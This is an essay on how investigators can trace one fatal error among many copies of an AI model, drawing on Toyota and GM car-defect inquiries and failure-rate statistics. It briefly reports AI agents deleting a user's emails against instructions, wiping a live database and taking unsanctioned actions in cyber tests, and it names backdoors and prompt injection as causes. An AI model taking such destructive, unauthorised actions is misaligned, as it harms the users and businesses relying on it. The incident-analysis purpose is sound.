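# Finding the cause of one catastrophic failure among many copies of an AI model

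## One failure among many copies, and the ways it can arise

Companies that offer large language models run many copies of each model at once, perhaps thousands for a popular one. Each copy handles a different person or task, but all use the same learned weights. Suppose one copy makes a mistake that kills somebody while the rest appear to keep working. Investigators then have to find out whether anything was different about that copy and, if so, what. If the cause was a faulty chip, the company can replace it, but a defect shared by every copy may cause more deaths, and the company may have to withdraw the model.

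Crash investigators have long faced a similar problem, since a fatal crash may result from a manufacturing defect in one car or from a design flaw shared by every car of that model.

### What the copies share and where they differ

A large language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Its weights, which are learned numbers, determine how it does this. Every intact copy of one version has identical weights. Copies inside one product usually also share a system prompt, the instructions that the business behind the product puts at the start of each session. They share most of a serving stack, meaning the chips, compilers, routing and software that run the weights and return the output.

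Copies differ most in their context, which is everything the model can read at a given moment. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, includes among the inputs the system prompt, the user's messages, and any tool results, documents and search results.

A copy that has been at work for a while also has conversation history, saved memory, summaries and open files that other copies lack. This session state can cause a failure even without an unusual message from outside. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) mentions an email assistant running on the agent software OpenClaw, whose user had told it to propose deletions but not carry them out. The assistant lost that instruction when it compacted its context into a shorter form, and it deleted over 200 emails.

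A copy can also fail by chance. The model's weights only determine probabilities for the next token, and the software usually picks the token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It then adds the token to the context and repeats. One unlikely draw early in an answer changes the context for every later token, so two copies that start from the same context can give quite different answers.

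Copies also run on different chips and at different times. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, each with its own optimizations, according to a company post that Willison (2025) quotes. The databases and web pages that a copy consults change over time.

On healthy hardware, every copy of a model produces essentially the same probabilities from the same context, so the copies don't differ in character. Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message, because Claude's responses are "more like policies than individual choices". An investigator can likewise treat a bad answer as one sample from the responses any copy might have given in that context.

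### An invented case: one death in 10 million sessions

In a hypothetical case, a group of hospitals uses an AI assistant to calculate drug doses. A nurse names the drug and the patient, and the assistant reads the patient's record and returns a dose. It has run 10 million sessions on 10,000 chips, or about 1,000 sessions per chip. In one session, it returns a dose of 5 milligrams when the correct dose is 0.5. The nurse gives the tenfold overdose and the patient dies. Nobody has reported another error like it, but others may have occurred, since a nurse who notices an absurd dose may ignore it without reporting it.

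Real cases involving language models offer less evidence. The AI agents that attacked real systems in 2026 did so mostly during tests, and the detailed public investigations of those incidents report no deaths. For example, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) own cyber tests, but the inquiry found no resulting real-world harm, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Outside testing, Wang and colleagues catalogued 72 agent incidents that caused real harm, most commonly data loss.

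### Five candidate causes

An unusual input is something in the context that few or no other copies read. Perhaps the patient's record came from a clinic abroad that writes doses with a decimal comma, and the copy read "0,5 mg" as 5 mg.

Session state could cause the same overdose even if the patient's record were ordinary. If the nurse had kept one session open all night, the running summary might still have held the previous patient's weight of 70 kilograms when the new patient was a baby weighing 7 kilograms.

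A hardware or serving fault is a failure in the systems that run the model, while the weights and the context are intact. A chip can return a wrong number without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Software can also misroute a request or garble the output. Such faults can affect only some requests. InfoQ (2025) reported on a set of bugs that Anthropic described that year, including a routing error that affected 16% of requests to its Sonnet 4 model at the worst hour. Two other bugs overlapped with it, and the mix of user complaints pointed to no single cause.

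Tampering means that somebody deliberately altered the model, its inputs or its records.

A shared flaw is a defect in the weights or common design that every copy has, whether or not it has caused a visible error. For example, the dosing model might handle decimal commas badly in general, or its designers might never have added a maximum-dose check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that when one model powers many applications, its faults can spread to all of them.

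These causes overlap, and tampering overlaps with the others the most. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, list root causes that include poisoned training data, hidden backdoors, prompt injection (planted instructions in the text a model reads) and swapping one model for another. Poisoned training data can leave a flaw in every copy, while a planted instruction in one patient's record is an unusual input that somebody added on purpose. Investigators who establish tampering therefore know that a person meant to interfere, but they still have to find out where the interference took effect. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also include the intact model that does harm without an attack, and they warn that failures in the model and failures in the input can look alike from outside, so investigators can't identify the cause just from the 5 milligrams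 on the nurse's screen.

### Why bad luck counts as a shared flaw

Chance seems to be missing from the list. Maybe the input was ordinary, the chip was sound, and random sampling picked a bad token.

That can happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term elicitation probability for the chance that a fixed query produces a given behaviour. If *n* sessions have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

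1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Suppose every dosing session had a one-in-10-million chance of a tenfold overdose. Over 10 million sessions, the hospitals should expect one overdose on average, with about a 63% chance of at least one. A trial of 10,000 sessions before launch would have had only about a one-in-1,000 chance of including one.

Experiments show that such low probabilities are real and that ordinary tests miss them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. They first took one answer per request with randomness switched off, so that the model always chose its most probable next token. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.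 For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These are small models and the requests invited harm, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a dosing assistant would fail. But there too, one good answer, or even a hundred, cannot rule out a rare bad one.

The probability of the bad answer depends on the weights and the context, and every copy has the same weights. Every copy given the same context had the same small chance of producing the bad answer, and this one happened to sample it. Switching off that copy doesn't reduce the risk, because the remaining copies should still produce about one overdose in the next 10 million sessions. Chance in sampling therefore belongs under shared flaws.

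Sampling gives almost every output some tiny probability, so strictly speaking, every model is flawed in every conceivable way by this standard. The practical question is whether the rate is too high for the harm at stake. Even a rate of one in 10 million would mean about one tenfold overdose a month if the assistant handled 10 million sessions a month.

Investigators also shouldn't be too quick to blame bad luck. Wang and colleagues took 208 sessions in which AI agents had done harm and had the same model choose again, five times, at the first harmful step in each. Only 14 sessions were rare slips, where the model mostly chose differently on the repeats. That share is probably lower than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers had built the scenarios around a known hazard. Still, it suggests that when an agent does something disastrous, the same model will often do it again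 in the same situation.

### Trigger and flaw

A rate of one in 10 million can arise in different ways. Every session might carry the same tiny risk, or nearly all sessions might carry almost none while one session, the one with the decimal comma, was almost certain to go wrong. The hospitals would expect about one overdose in either case. Jones and colleagues find that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, which is closer to the second case.

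In that story, the flaw is the model's tendency to misread decimal commas, which all the copies share. The comma is the trigger, the condition that turned the flaw into a failure on one occasion. "The input caused it" and "the model caused it" are both true, so a hospital and a developer could disagree about the cause and both be right. The other sessions had no failures, but that doesn't settle the question, because no other copy had to read a decimal comma.

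A real incident followed the same pattern. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of a business called SaaStr. Reports attributed the deletion to a set-up in which development work and the live site shared a database. Wang and colleagues recreated the situation offline, so that running the project's routine tests would wipe the live records, and tested current models in it. The models wiped the records in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database and everything else stayed the same, the records remained intact in all 15 sessions. The shared database was therefore the trigger, but agents could have avoided the damage by checking what the tests would do before running them, and many did not.

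A failure can also have more than two causes. In 62 of the 208 harmful sessions, Wang and colleagues found two or more single-element edits that each at least halved the rate of harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) likewise treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes, some in the system and some in its surroundings.

### Two questions to ask of every suspect

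Would the failure have happened without it? With a model that samples its output, the answer is usually a change in probability. Wang and colleagues write the effect of a suspected hazard *H* on a harm *h* as

τ = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)],

where "do" means that the experimenter puts the hazard in or takes it out, and doesn't merely observe whether it was there. Across 108 rebuilt scenarios, five current models did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard present, and in at most 1% without it.

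That still leaves open how far the problem extends. To find out, we can ask whether a different copy, running on a different chip with exactly the same context, would have made the same mistake. If so, the problem was not specific to the copy involved in the patient's death.

The evidence suggests that copies tend to fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured the link between two agents' failures with the odds ratio, which is the odds that one agent fails when the other has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the other has succeeded. The ratio is 1 for independent agents. The highest figure, about 784, came from two agents on the same model where one handed its work to the other. Some of that may come from bad work spoiling the next agent's input, but the link also appeared when the agents worked separately. The paper concludes that a second instance of the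 same model adds "almost no independent evidence". This is a problem for a hospital that hopes to catch errors by having one copy check another, but it helps an investigator, who can use a fresh copy in place of the one that failed.

Even switching to a rival company's model may do little to avoid the same failure. The study's lowest odds ratio, for agents from different vendors, was still about 18.5. In Wang and colleagues' rebuilt incidents, differences between models explained 2% of the variation in harm, while differences between scenarios explained 75%.

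Applied to the dosing case, the two questions point to different remedies:

| Suspected cause | Would the overdose have happened without it? | Would another copy have failed in its place? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual input | Very unlikely with the dose written the usual way | Yes, if it had read the same record | Block or convert the input, then look for the flaw it set off |
| Session state | Very unlikely in a fresh session | Only with the same history or memory | Clear the state and fix how the product stores or summarises it |
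| Hardware or serving fault | No, on sound equipment | Not on a healthy chip, but perhaps behind the same faulty software | Replace the chip or repair the software |
| Tampering | No, with the original material | Every copy, if the intruder altered the common weights; otherwise only copies that met the altered part | Restore the original and close the way in |
| Shared flaw with a trigger | Very unlikely with the flaw repaired | Yes, given the same trigger | Recall or retrain the model, or add an outside check |
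| Shared flaw that shows by chance | Less likely with the bad output's probability lowered | Probably not on that draw, but it ran the same risk | Recall or retrain the model, or add an outside check |

Misidentifying the cause does harm in either direction. If the fault is in the weights but the company replaces a chip and ends the investigation, every other copy keeps the defect. If the company withdraws the model over one bad chip, hospitals lose a working tool and return to whatever they used before, which may have made more mistakes.

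When a failure has both a trigger and a flaw behind it, the company probably needs to fix both. It could convert decimal commas to points the same afternoon, but that removes only the known trigger, and a model that misreads commas may misread other things too.

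## How car investigators separate a faulty vehicle from a faulty design

One of the most thorough public attempts to tell a faulty car from a faulty design concerned Toyotas that drivers said had sped up on their own.

An engine's throttle is a valve that lets in air, and opening it increases power. In older Toyota Camrys, a mechanical linkage connected the accelerator pedal to the throttle. From the 2002 model on, sensors in the pedal sent a signal to the engine computer, which opened the throttle with a motor. In principle, a computer fault could open the throttle without anyone touching the pedal.

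In August 2009, a Lexus (Toyota's luxury brand) went out of control near San Diego, killing all four people inside. Investigators found that a floor mat made for another model had trapped the accelerator pedal. *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), by the US road safety agency NHTSA, attributes such incidents to trapped pedals and a second mechanical defect, pedals that stuck. Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles for the two defects. Some drivers still suspected the electronics, and in March 2010 the agency brought in NASA engineers.

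### Choosing where to look

According to NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), a manufacturing fault is usually linked to a particular batch of parts or production run, so complaints about it should cluster around that batch or run.

These complaints came from cars with different pedals, throttles and engine computers, and the engineers couldn't find a single Toyota that would repeatedly accelerate out of control in tests. Without a cluster of complaints or such a car to take apart, they decided that searching for a manufacturing cause wasn't feasible, so they studied the design instead.

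This decision about where to look didn't rule out a manufacturing fault. In a typical complaint, the car accelerated for seconds to minutes, showed no damage afterwards and never did it again. An intermittent fault in a few cars could look like that. Reports were also rare, at about one per 100,000 vehicles a year, or one per 1.4 billion miles, so nobody could expect to see a runaway by test-driving a few cars.

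### Elimination with a fishbone diagram

A fishbone diagram puts the failure at the head and the possible causes on the bones, which branch into more specific causes. Investigators then try to confirm or rule out each cause by analysis or testing. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, the appendix with the diagrams, covers nine areas: throttle control, the pedal, cruise control, idle speed, transmission and stability control, electrical power, software, environmental effects such as radio interference, and mechanical faults. NASA listed the mechanical faults for completeness but did not study them.

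One possible cause is a poor electrical connection at the throttle. Extra resistance on the wire that powers the throttle's position sensors lowers their readings. The computer then treats the throttle as more closed than it is and opens it to compensate. The engineers calculated that this could open the throttle by only about 3 degrees, and that if the added resistance exceeded roughly 40 ohms, the computer would detect the fault and enter a fail-safe mode. The worst complaints described acceleration that would have needed an opening of more than 25 degrees. A poor connection might therefore explain a fast idle, but not a car that seemed to overpower its brakes.

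Most of the drivers' cars had shown no diagnostic trouble code, the fault record a mechanic reads from the engine computer, so the engineers mostly looked for causes that could open the throttle without setting one.

Investigators also ruled out some theories by comparing different versions of the car. One outsider suggested that solar activity had disturbed the magnetic sensors in newer Toyotas. NASA replied that many of the complaints came from cars built before Toyota used those sensors, and that the Earth's magnetic field was far too weak anyway.

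NHTSA supplied six cars from owners who had complained, covering three generations of the throttle system. The engineers exposed them to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up. The engineers also analysed more than 280,000 lines of software and found no defect that would open the throttle by itself.

### Tin whiskers and the missing repairs

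Two possible electronic causes of a large throttle opening remained. The main processor's software might malfunction without the computer's monitoring system detecting it, or two faults in the pedal sensors might together imitate a real press of the pedal.

The engineers had physical evidence for part of the pedal theory. One owner had complained that her accelerator responded oddly, and NASA took the pedal apart and found a tin whisker, a hairlike metal crystal that can grow from tin plating. It had formed a short circuit between the outputs of the two pedal sensors. Another whisker of similar length had grown nearby but wasn't touching anything. The engineers also found whiskers in similar places in pedals of the same type that had not failed.

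So the failed pedal was not the only one prone to growing whiskers, though it may have been the only one that short-circuited. Investigators could not have learned this by examining the failed pedal alone.

The short circuit could make a car run away only in combination with another fault, which needed a resistance in a narrow range and the right timing. On its own, if the short circuit formed while the car was moving, the computer set a trouble code and limited the throttle. If it formed while the car was off and the driver then started the engine with the pedal partly pressed, the computer set no code and the throttle could jump to 15 degrees, but releasing the pedal still closed it.

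To judge whether such pairs of faults were happening on the road, the engineers looked at warranty repairs. They reasoned that single faults should be far more common than exact pairs, and that most single faults would turn on a warning light and send the owner to a dealer. NASA counted 408 complaints about 2002–2006 Camrys that suggested a large throttle opening with weak or unclear braking. If paired faults had caused all of them, and one faulty pedal in 100 developed the matching second fault, there should have been about 40,000 faulty pedals. But the National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* reports that the engineers found fewer relevant repairs than complaints of high-power acceleration.

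This is a good argument against paired pedal faults as the main explanation for hundreds of complaints. It is much weaker against such faults as the cause of one or two, and it does little to rule out software faults, which might leave no part for a dealer to replace.

NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers described. It also wrote that no reasonable amount of testing could prove such a complex system free of errors, and that the lack of proof against the system "does not vindicate" it. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood left out these caveats when he announced the results in February 2011, saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas" (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2019).

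### What the crash recorders showed

NHTSA had another source of evidence in event data recorders, which save a few seconds of data around a crash. Its investigators examined 58 crashes in which somebody had reported or suspected unintended acceleration. The National Academies describe how they sorted them:

| Crashes | What investigators concluded |
|---|---|
| 5 | The crash was too mild for the recorder to save data |
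| 1 | The recorded values were clearly wrong |
| 12 | The crash did not look like unintended acceleration, since the recorder showed neither braking nor acceleration |
| 1 | A floor mat had trapped the pedal |
| 39 | The driver had most likely pressed the wrong pedal |

In 29 of the last 39 crashes, the recorder showed no braking. In six more, the brake came on only at the moment of the crash or one second before. The accelerator reading was steady or rising in 35 of the 39. Most of these drivers had probably stepped on the accelerator, thinking it was the brake. That would also explain why so many people reported that their brakes had failed just as the car took off.

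The brake readings are better evidence than the accelerator readings. The recorder saves a voltage from the accelerator pedal's sensors, so if two sensor faults imitated a pressed pedal, it might well show one. The brake signal comes from a separate switch, which a driver pressing hard on the brake should have turned on.

The recorders also couldn't help with the car that NASA studied most closely. The 2005 Camry's recorder saved nothing from before a crash.

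When a driver presses the wrong pedal, "driver error" can be a fair description of the crash, but the car's design may also have contributed and may need fixing. In the 1980s, NHTSA calculated 556 complaints of unintended acceleration per 100,000 Audi 5000s, compared with an average of 28 for all cars, though publicity had raised the Audi figure. Government investigators concluded that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal, but they also noticed that the Audi's pedals and seat were arranged differently from those in comparable American cars, and that a faulty idle control could make the engine surge and startle the driver. NHTSA's testers thought the accelerator in the 2002 Camry felt somewhat like the brake.

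### The critics' objections

In *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), Kane, Liberman and colleagues criticized all three kinds of data. They worked for Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy that had been following the Toyota complaints since 2009.

NASA had seen no consistent rise in complaints across Toyota's models when the company introduced electronic throttles, but had seen jumps after news coverage. Kane and colleagues replied that complaints did rise sharply for some models, including the Camry, and that nobody had run a proper statistical test. They cited a separate analysis in which Camrys with electronic throttles drew complaints at a higher rate than older Camrys even before the publicity. If that analysis is right, publicity can't explain the whole difference, but several explanations remain, since a new model may also have a new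 pedal feel or a hesitant transmission. Kane and colleagues also found it odd that NASA called drivers' accounts unreliable and then used them to estimate throttle angles.

Their objections to the warranty data are stronger. Toyota's records covered about three years per car, as NASA acknowledged. The pedal with the whisker came from a 2003 Camry and failed in 2009, so the best physical evidence in the inquiry would never have appeared in those records. Kane and colleagues also reported that Exponent, a firm Toyota's lawyers had hired to help defend the company in court, did the warranty analysis NHTSA relied on. Exponent's role doesn't make the analysis wrong, but other researchers could not check it because the data were secret.

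Kane and colleagues pointed to a 2007 RAV4 whose recorder showed the brakes off for the last five seconds before the crash, but also showed the car slowing at 0.25 g. They calculated that it should have been speeding up at 0.3 to 0.5 g, and thought the driver was probably braking against an open throttle. In another crash, a Toyota pickup's recorder gave a change in speed of 177 mph. After Toyota corrected the software that read the data, the figure became 1.4 mph, even though the crash had wrecked the truck.

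These examples show that investigators shouldn't accept a recorder reading that conflicts with the physical evidence, but they don't establish that the recorder missed braking in most of the 29 crashes where it recorded none. Kane and colleagues called their review of the recordings preliminary.

The National Academies reviewed the inquiry and judged that NHTSA was justified in closing it, which fits the agency's job. To establish a safety defect, NHTSA has to show that a substantial number of failures have happened or are likely to happen. It does not try to prove that a system is sound. Closing the inquiry therefore explains little to the family of someone who died in one particular car.

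### The Bookout trial

In 2007, a 2005 Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Neither of Toyota's pedal recalls covered that model year. Toyota's lawyers argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake and reached the brake too late. The plaintiffs blamed the electronic throttle, and the case went to trial in October 2013.

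Their main software witness was Michael Barr, an embedded-systems engineer. His team had spent about 18 months with Toyota's source code in a secure room in Maryland. Barr, in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for his testimony, told the jury how a tiny memory error could produce a runaway car:

1. The engine computer ran 24 small programs, called tasks. One of them, "Task X", read the accelerator pedal, calculated how far to open the throttle and wrote the number into memory.
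2. Another task read that number and drove the throttle motor.
3. The operating system kept its own list of tasks in memory. A single wrong bit in that list could stop Task X while the other tasks carried on.
4. The motor task then kept using the last number that Task X had written. If the number called for a half-open throttle, the throttle stayed half open, whatever the driver did with the accelerator.
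5. When the driver switched the car off and on again, all the tasks started normally. The computer had not logged the error, so the evidence was gone.

A bit can flip because radiation strikes a chip or because a software bug writes to the wrong place. Barr found several kinds of bug that could cause such a write. For example, the program's stack, a region of memory that fills as functions call one another, could reach 94% of its space, not counting functions that call themselves. The operating system's data lay just past the end of that space, so an overflow could overwrite it.

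The car had several layers of protection, but Barr argued that all of them could miss the death of Task X:

| Protection | Why it could fail |
|---|---|
| Duplicate copies of important values | Toyota had not duplicated the throttle command or the operating system's task list |
| Fail-safe modes and trouble codes | Task X itself ran the fail-safe modes and set most of the codes |
| A watchdog timer, which restarts the computer when software stops checking in | A hardware timer did the checking in, so most tasks could die without a restart |
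| A separate monitor chip | It could not tell what the driver wanted, and its brake check reacted only when the brake switch changed |

The last gap mattered most in an emergency, because if the driver was already pressing the brake when Task X died, the monitor chip would not act until the driver fully released the pedal. Few people would think to release the brake in a runaway car. Pumping it could make matters worse, because an open throttle cuts the vacuum that assists the brakes. Koopman (2014), in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*, cites government measurements in which drivers needed an average of 175 pounds of force to hold a car at full throttle without that assistance, and at most about 44 pounds with it.

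Testers confirmed the later steps in real cars. In one test, Task X stopped while the cruise control was set to 68 mph. The car accelerated past 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

NASA had missed this partly because its information was wrong or incomplete. According to Barr, Toyota told NASA that the stack was at most 41% full. NASA also believed that the main processor's memory had hardware to detect and correct flipped bits, which the 2005 Camry lacked, and nobody gave NASA the monitor chip's software. A fishbone diagram can mislead investigators if they rule out causes based on wrong facts, and here they had ruled one out because of a protection that didn't exist.

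### "It could happen" and "it happened in this car"

Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who also testified for the plaintiffs, has a rough calculation for how often random hardware faults should occur. Toyota built about 430,000 Camrys a year. At an hour of driving a day, one year's production runs for about 157 million hours annually. Koopman assumes one hardware fault per 100,000 hours on a chip, the low end of published estimates, and that 2% of faults are dangerous. This gives

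157 million × (1 ÷ 100,000) × 0.02 ≈ 31

dangerous faults a year, or one every 12 days. The fail-safes would catch some of them, and the calculation doesn't tell us how many would hit Task X. But a fault that no test driver will ever see can still be routine in a fleet. Toyota's 35 million miles of testing, even with 11 million hours of testing on individual software modules, amounted to perhaps an hour or two per car sold.

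All of this evidence supports the claim that the failure could happen. Testers had shown what a car does once Task X stops running, and Barr had shown ways in which it might stop, but nobody had a recording of it stopping in Bookout's car.

Barr relied on the circumstances of the crash to conclude that the failure had actually happened. A witness described an alert driver using the brakes. The skid marks were 150 feet long, and another expert said the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed. Photographs showed no sign of a trapped pedal, and inspectors found no mechanical fault. Reports that the car sped up when the driver pumped the brakes matched the test results. Barr said he could not identify the specific software defect with certainty, but he thought the undetected death of Task X was more likely than not. Toyota's expert answered that no realistic fault explained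 the crash and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure.

The jury had to decide whether defects in the throttle system had caused this crash. In a US civil case the usual standard is "more likely than not", which is much lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. If we simplify the dispute to a stuck throttle against a wrong pedal, we can write the comparison as

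odds of a stuck throttle = (how common stuck throttles are ÷ how common pedal errors are) × (how well a stuck throttle predicts the evidence ÷ how well a pedal error predicts it).

Barr's account of Task X shows only that the first number is above zero. Suppose pedal errors cause ten times as many crashes of this kind as stuck throttles do. The plaintiffs should then win only if the skid marks, the witness's account and the other evidence are together more than ten times as likely with a stuck throttle as with a pedal error. Toyota's lawyers said that Bookout did brake in the end, so some skid marks would be expected in either case. The argument therefore depended on details such as how long the marks were.

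The jury awarded Bookout and Schwarz's estate $1.5 million each in compensation. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. A year later, Koopman noted that the company still disputed that its system was flawed.

The verdict and NASA's report are compatible. NASA examined whether the electronics were a likely source of hundreds of complaints, while the jury considered one crash and had more information about the software. The throttle system could have caused the crash that killed Schwarz even if drivers pressing the wrong pedal caused nearly all the others. We can't determine with any confidence from either result what happened inside that engine computer. Only a record from the computer could have shown that, and NASA had noted in 2011 that the cars could not save the state of their software from before an incident.

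### The ignition switch with the same part number

Comparing sister cars works only if investigators know which cars are really alike. The standard example of this going wrong comes from General Motors.

In the early 2000s, GM began fitting small cars such as the Chevrolet Cobalt with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock or a heavy key ring could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then shut off, the driver lost power steering, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. In 2006, a GM engineer approved a better switch with a longer plunger and a stronger spring, but the part number stayed the same.

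GM's investigators later noticed that the airbag failures seemed to stop with the 2008 models. They couldn't work out why, because GM's records listed the same switch for the old and new cars. In 2013, an engineer working for the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a 2005 Cobalt, took apart old and new switches and saw that they differed. GM began recalling the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

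Mechanics had repaired some newer cars with old switches from stock. Because the old and new switches shared a part number, GM couldn't tell which cars those were even after the discovery, so it had to extend the recall to the later models.

An AI company could create the same confusion by changing a model without changing its name. Suppose the company behind the dosing assistant retrains it a week after the overdose, for unrelated reasons, and the new weights handle decimal commas correctly. Investigators, unaware of the change, give the model the patient's record 1,000 times and get 0.5 milligrams every time. They would probably blame a bad chip or very bad luck, even though every copy running on the day of the death had the flaw.

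Investigators can also underestimate the failure rate. If the company introduced the flaw in an update, 9 million of the 10 million sessions might have run on a sound version. The flawed version's failure rate would then be one in a million, ten times the apparent rate. A change to the system prompt or the serving software could mislead investigators in the same way as a change to the weights. Customers may not see any of these changes, so investigators need the exact version of every part that could affect the answer, not just the product name.

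### What carries over to AI

Elimination carries over well, especially NASA's habit of asking whether a cause could produce a failure of the right size. In the dosing case, investigators might suspect that the assistant used the previous patient's weight. If that patient weighed 70 kilograms and the new one weighed 60, the mistake could not have made a weight-based dose ten times too large, so they could rule it out. They should also ask what an alarm would have caught, and check that the alarm existed.

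Investigators can also compare sister units when the failure is in an AI model. The equivalent of whiskers in working pedals is unreported sessions where a copy misread a decimal comma but the nurse noticed, or the error happened not to affect the dose. Investigators who look only at fatal sessions would miss these, just as NASA would have missed the other whiskers if it had opened only the broken pedal.

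Physical inspection is useful for only part of an AI system. Engineers can remove and test a damaged chip if somebody recorded which chip handled the session. Investigators can examine the weights in any intact copy of the same version. That is an advantage over cars, where only the failed pedal had that particular short circuit.

But whatever made the failed copy different from the others may exist only in temporary memory. Even after a crashed car is towed away, investigators can measure its skid marks and photograph its floor mats. When an AI session ends, though, the server can reuse its memory for the next customer within moments. Unless the company has saved the context, the session state and the output, the next nurse gets a working assistant and investigators have nothing to examine, much as restarting the Camry left them no evidence of what had happened to Task X.

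## Counting failures across copies

Even if nobody saved the fatal session, investigators can measure how often the assistant fails and check whether its failures share a chip, a hospital or a model version. This can help them tell whether the fault is in one place or in every copy.

### How much one failure reveals about the rate

One overdose in 10 million sessions suggests a rate of one in 10 million, but a single event is thin evidence. A much safer assistant could have been unlucky, and a much more dangerous one could have been lucky. If sessions fail independently and at a constant average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k failures when the expected number is μ:

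P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) ÷ k!

A 95% interval for μ, the expected number of overdoses, leaves out values that would make the observed count too surprising. The chance of seeing one or more overdoses is 2.5% if μ is 0.025, and the chance of seeing one or none is 2.5% if μ is 5.6. Dividing both values of μ by 10 million sessions gives a rate between about 2.5 in a billion and 5.6 in 10 million. At 10 million sessions a month, that could mean anything from one tenfold overdose every three years or so to five or six a month.

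The estimate is also biased, because nobody would be investigating if the count were zero. Suppose 100 hospital groups each run 10 million sessions, and the true rate is one in 100 million. About ten of the groups will have an overdose, and each of those will estimate a rate ten times too high. Pooling the sessions of all 100 groups removes the bias, and so does counting only the sessions after the first overdose.

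If n sessions pass without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. This is called the rule of three. It works because, at a failure rate of p, the chance of n sessions without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. A trial of 10,000 sessions without a failure before launch could therefore have missed a rate of three in 10,000, or 3,000 overdoses in 10 million sessions. After a repair, the company would need 30 million sessions without a failure to show that the rate was below one in 10 million. That would take three months at 10 million sessions a month.

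Ten million sessions may also be the wrong denominator. If only 20 of them involved a record with a decimal comma, and one of those ended in the overdose, the failure rate for such records is one in 20, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 25%. Even the low end is thousands of times the overall rate of one in ten million.

### When failures share a chip, a version or a hospital

NASA looked for complaints that clustered around a batch of parts. Investigators of an AI failure can group sessions in more ways, but each kind of cluster also has explanations that have nothing to do with the suspected fault:

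| What the failures share | Possible cause | Another explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | A hardware fault | The company routes one hospital's requests to that chip |
| Version | A flaw that arrived with an update | That version handled most of the sessions |
| User | Saved memory, or an unusual way of asking | That user reports errors more carefully than others do |
| Region | A local format such as the decimal comma, or a fault in one data centre | Hospitals there treat more children, whose doses are harder to calculate |
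| Time | An update, an outage or a changed database | News coverage prompted more reports |

Investigators have to compare the failures in each group with the number of sessions in it. If one version handled 90% of sessions, two unrelated overdoses would both occur in that version's sessions 81% of the time.

Groups can also overlap. If the company sends German hospitals' requests to a data centre in Frankfurt, the chips there will process most of the records with decimal commas, and failures caused by the commas will look like hardware failures. To tell the two causes apart, investigators need sessions in which chips elsewhere processed records with decimal commas, or Frankfurt chips processed records without them.

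Suppose a second patient receives a tenfold overdose, and both fatal sessions ran on the same chip out of 10,000 equally busy ones. The chance of such a match is 1 in 10,000 if the overdoses had nothing to do with the chip, but close to 1 if a bad chip causes nearly all the overdoses. The match is therefore about 10,000 times as likely with a bad chip as without one. Under Bayes' rule, the odds formula from the Bookout case, investigators multiply their earlier odds by this ratio. If they had put the odds of a bad chip at 1 to 100 after the first overdose, the match raises them to 100 to 1.

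This depends on how dangerous a bad chip would be. A chip 100 times as dangerous as the others would still produce only about 1% of the overdoses, because there are 9,999 others. The match would then multiply the odds by about 100, leaving them roughly even. It also depends on how the company routes requests. If both patients were in a hospital whose requests always went to one of the same ten chips, the chance of a match by luck would be one in ten, and the odds would rise only to 1 to 10.

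If the second overdose happened on a different chip, a single bad chip would be very unlikely to explain both overdoses, but faulty software running on many chips still could.

### Matches that turn up after a search

The odds of 100 to 1 also depend on investigators having had a reason to look at the chip. Suppose instead that they compared the two sessions on 200 log fields, each with 10,000 equally common values, until something matched. The chance that two unrelated overdoses would match on at least one field is about 1 in 50, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a single field chosen in advance.

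In Bayes' rule, searching many fields lowers the starting odds for each one. If investigators gave odds of 1 to 100 that one of the 200 fields was involved, but had no idea which, each field should start at about 1 to 20,000. A match on one field raises its odds only to 1 to 2. The chip field should start with better odds than most because engineers know that chips fail. A match on the last four digits of the patients' record numbers is just as improbable, but it shouldn't persuade anyone that those digits were involved.

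Broader groups produce chance matches even more often. With two equally busy versions and five equally busy regions, two unrelated overdoses would share a version, region, hour of the day or day of the week about two-thirds of the time.

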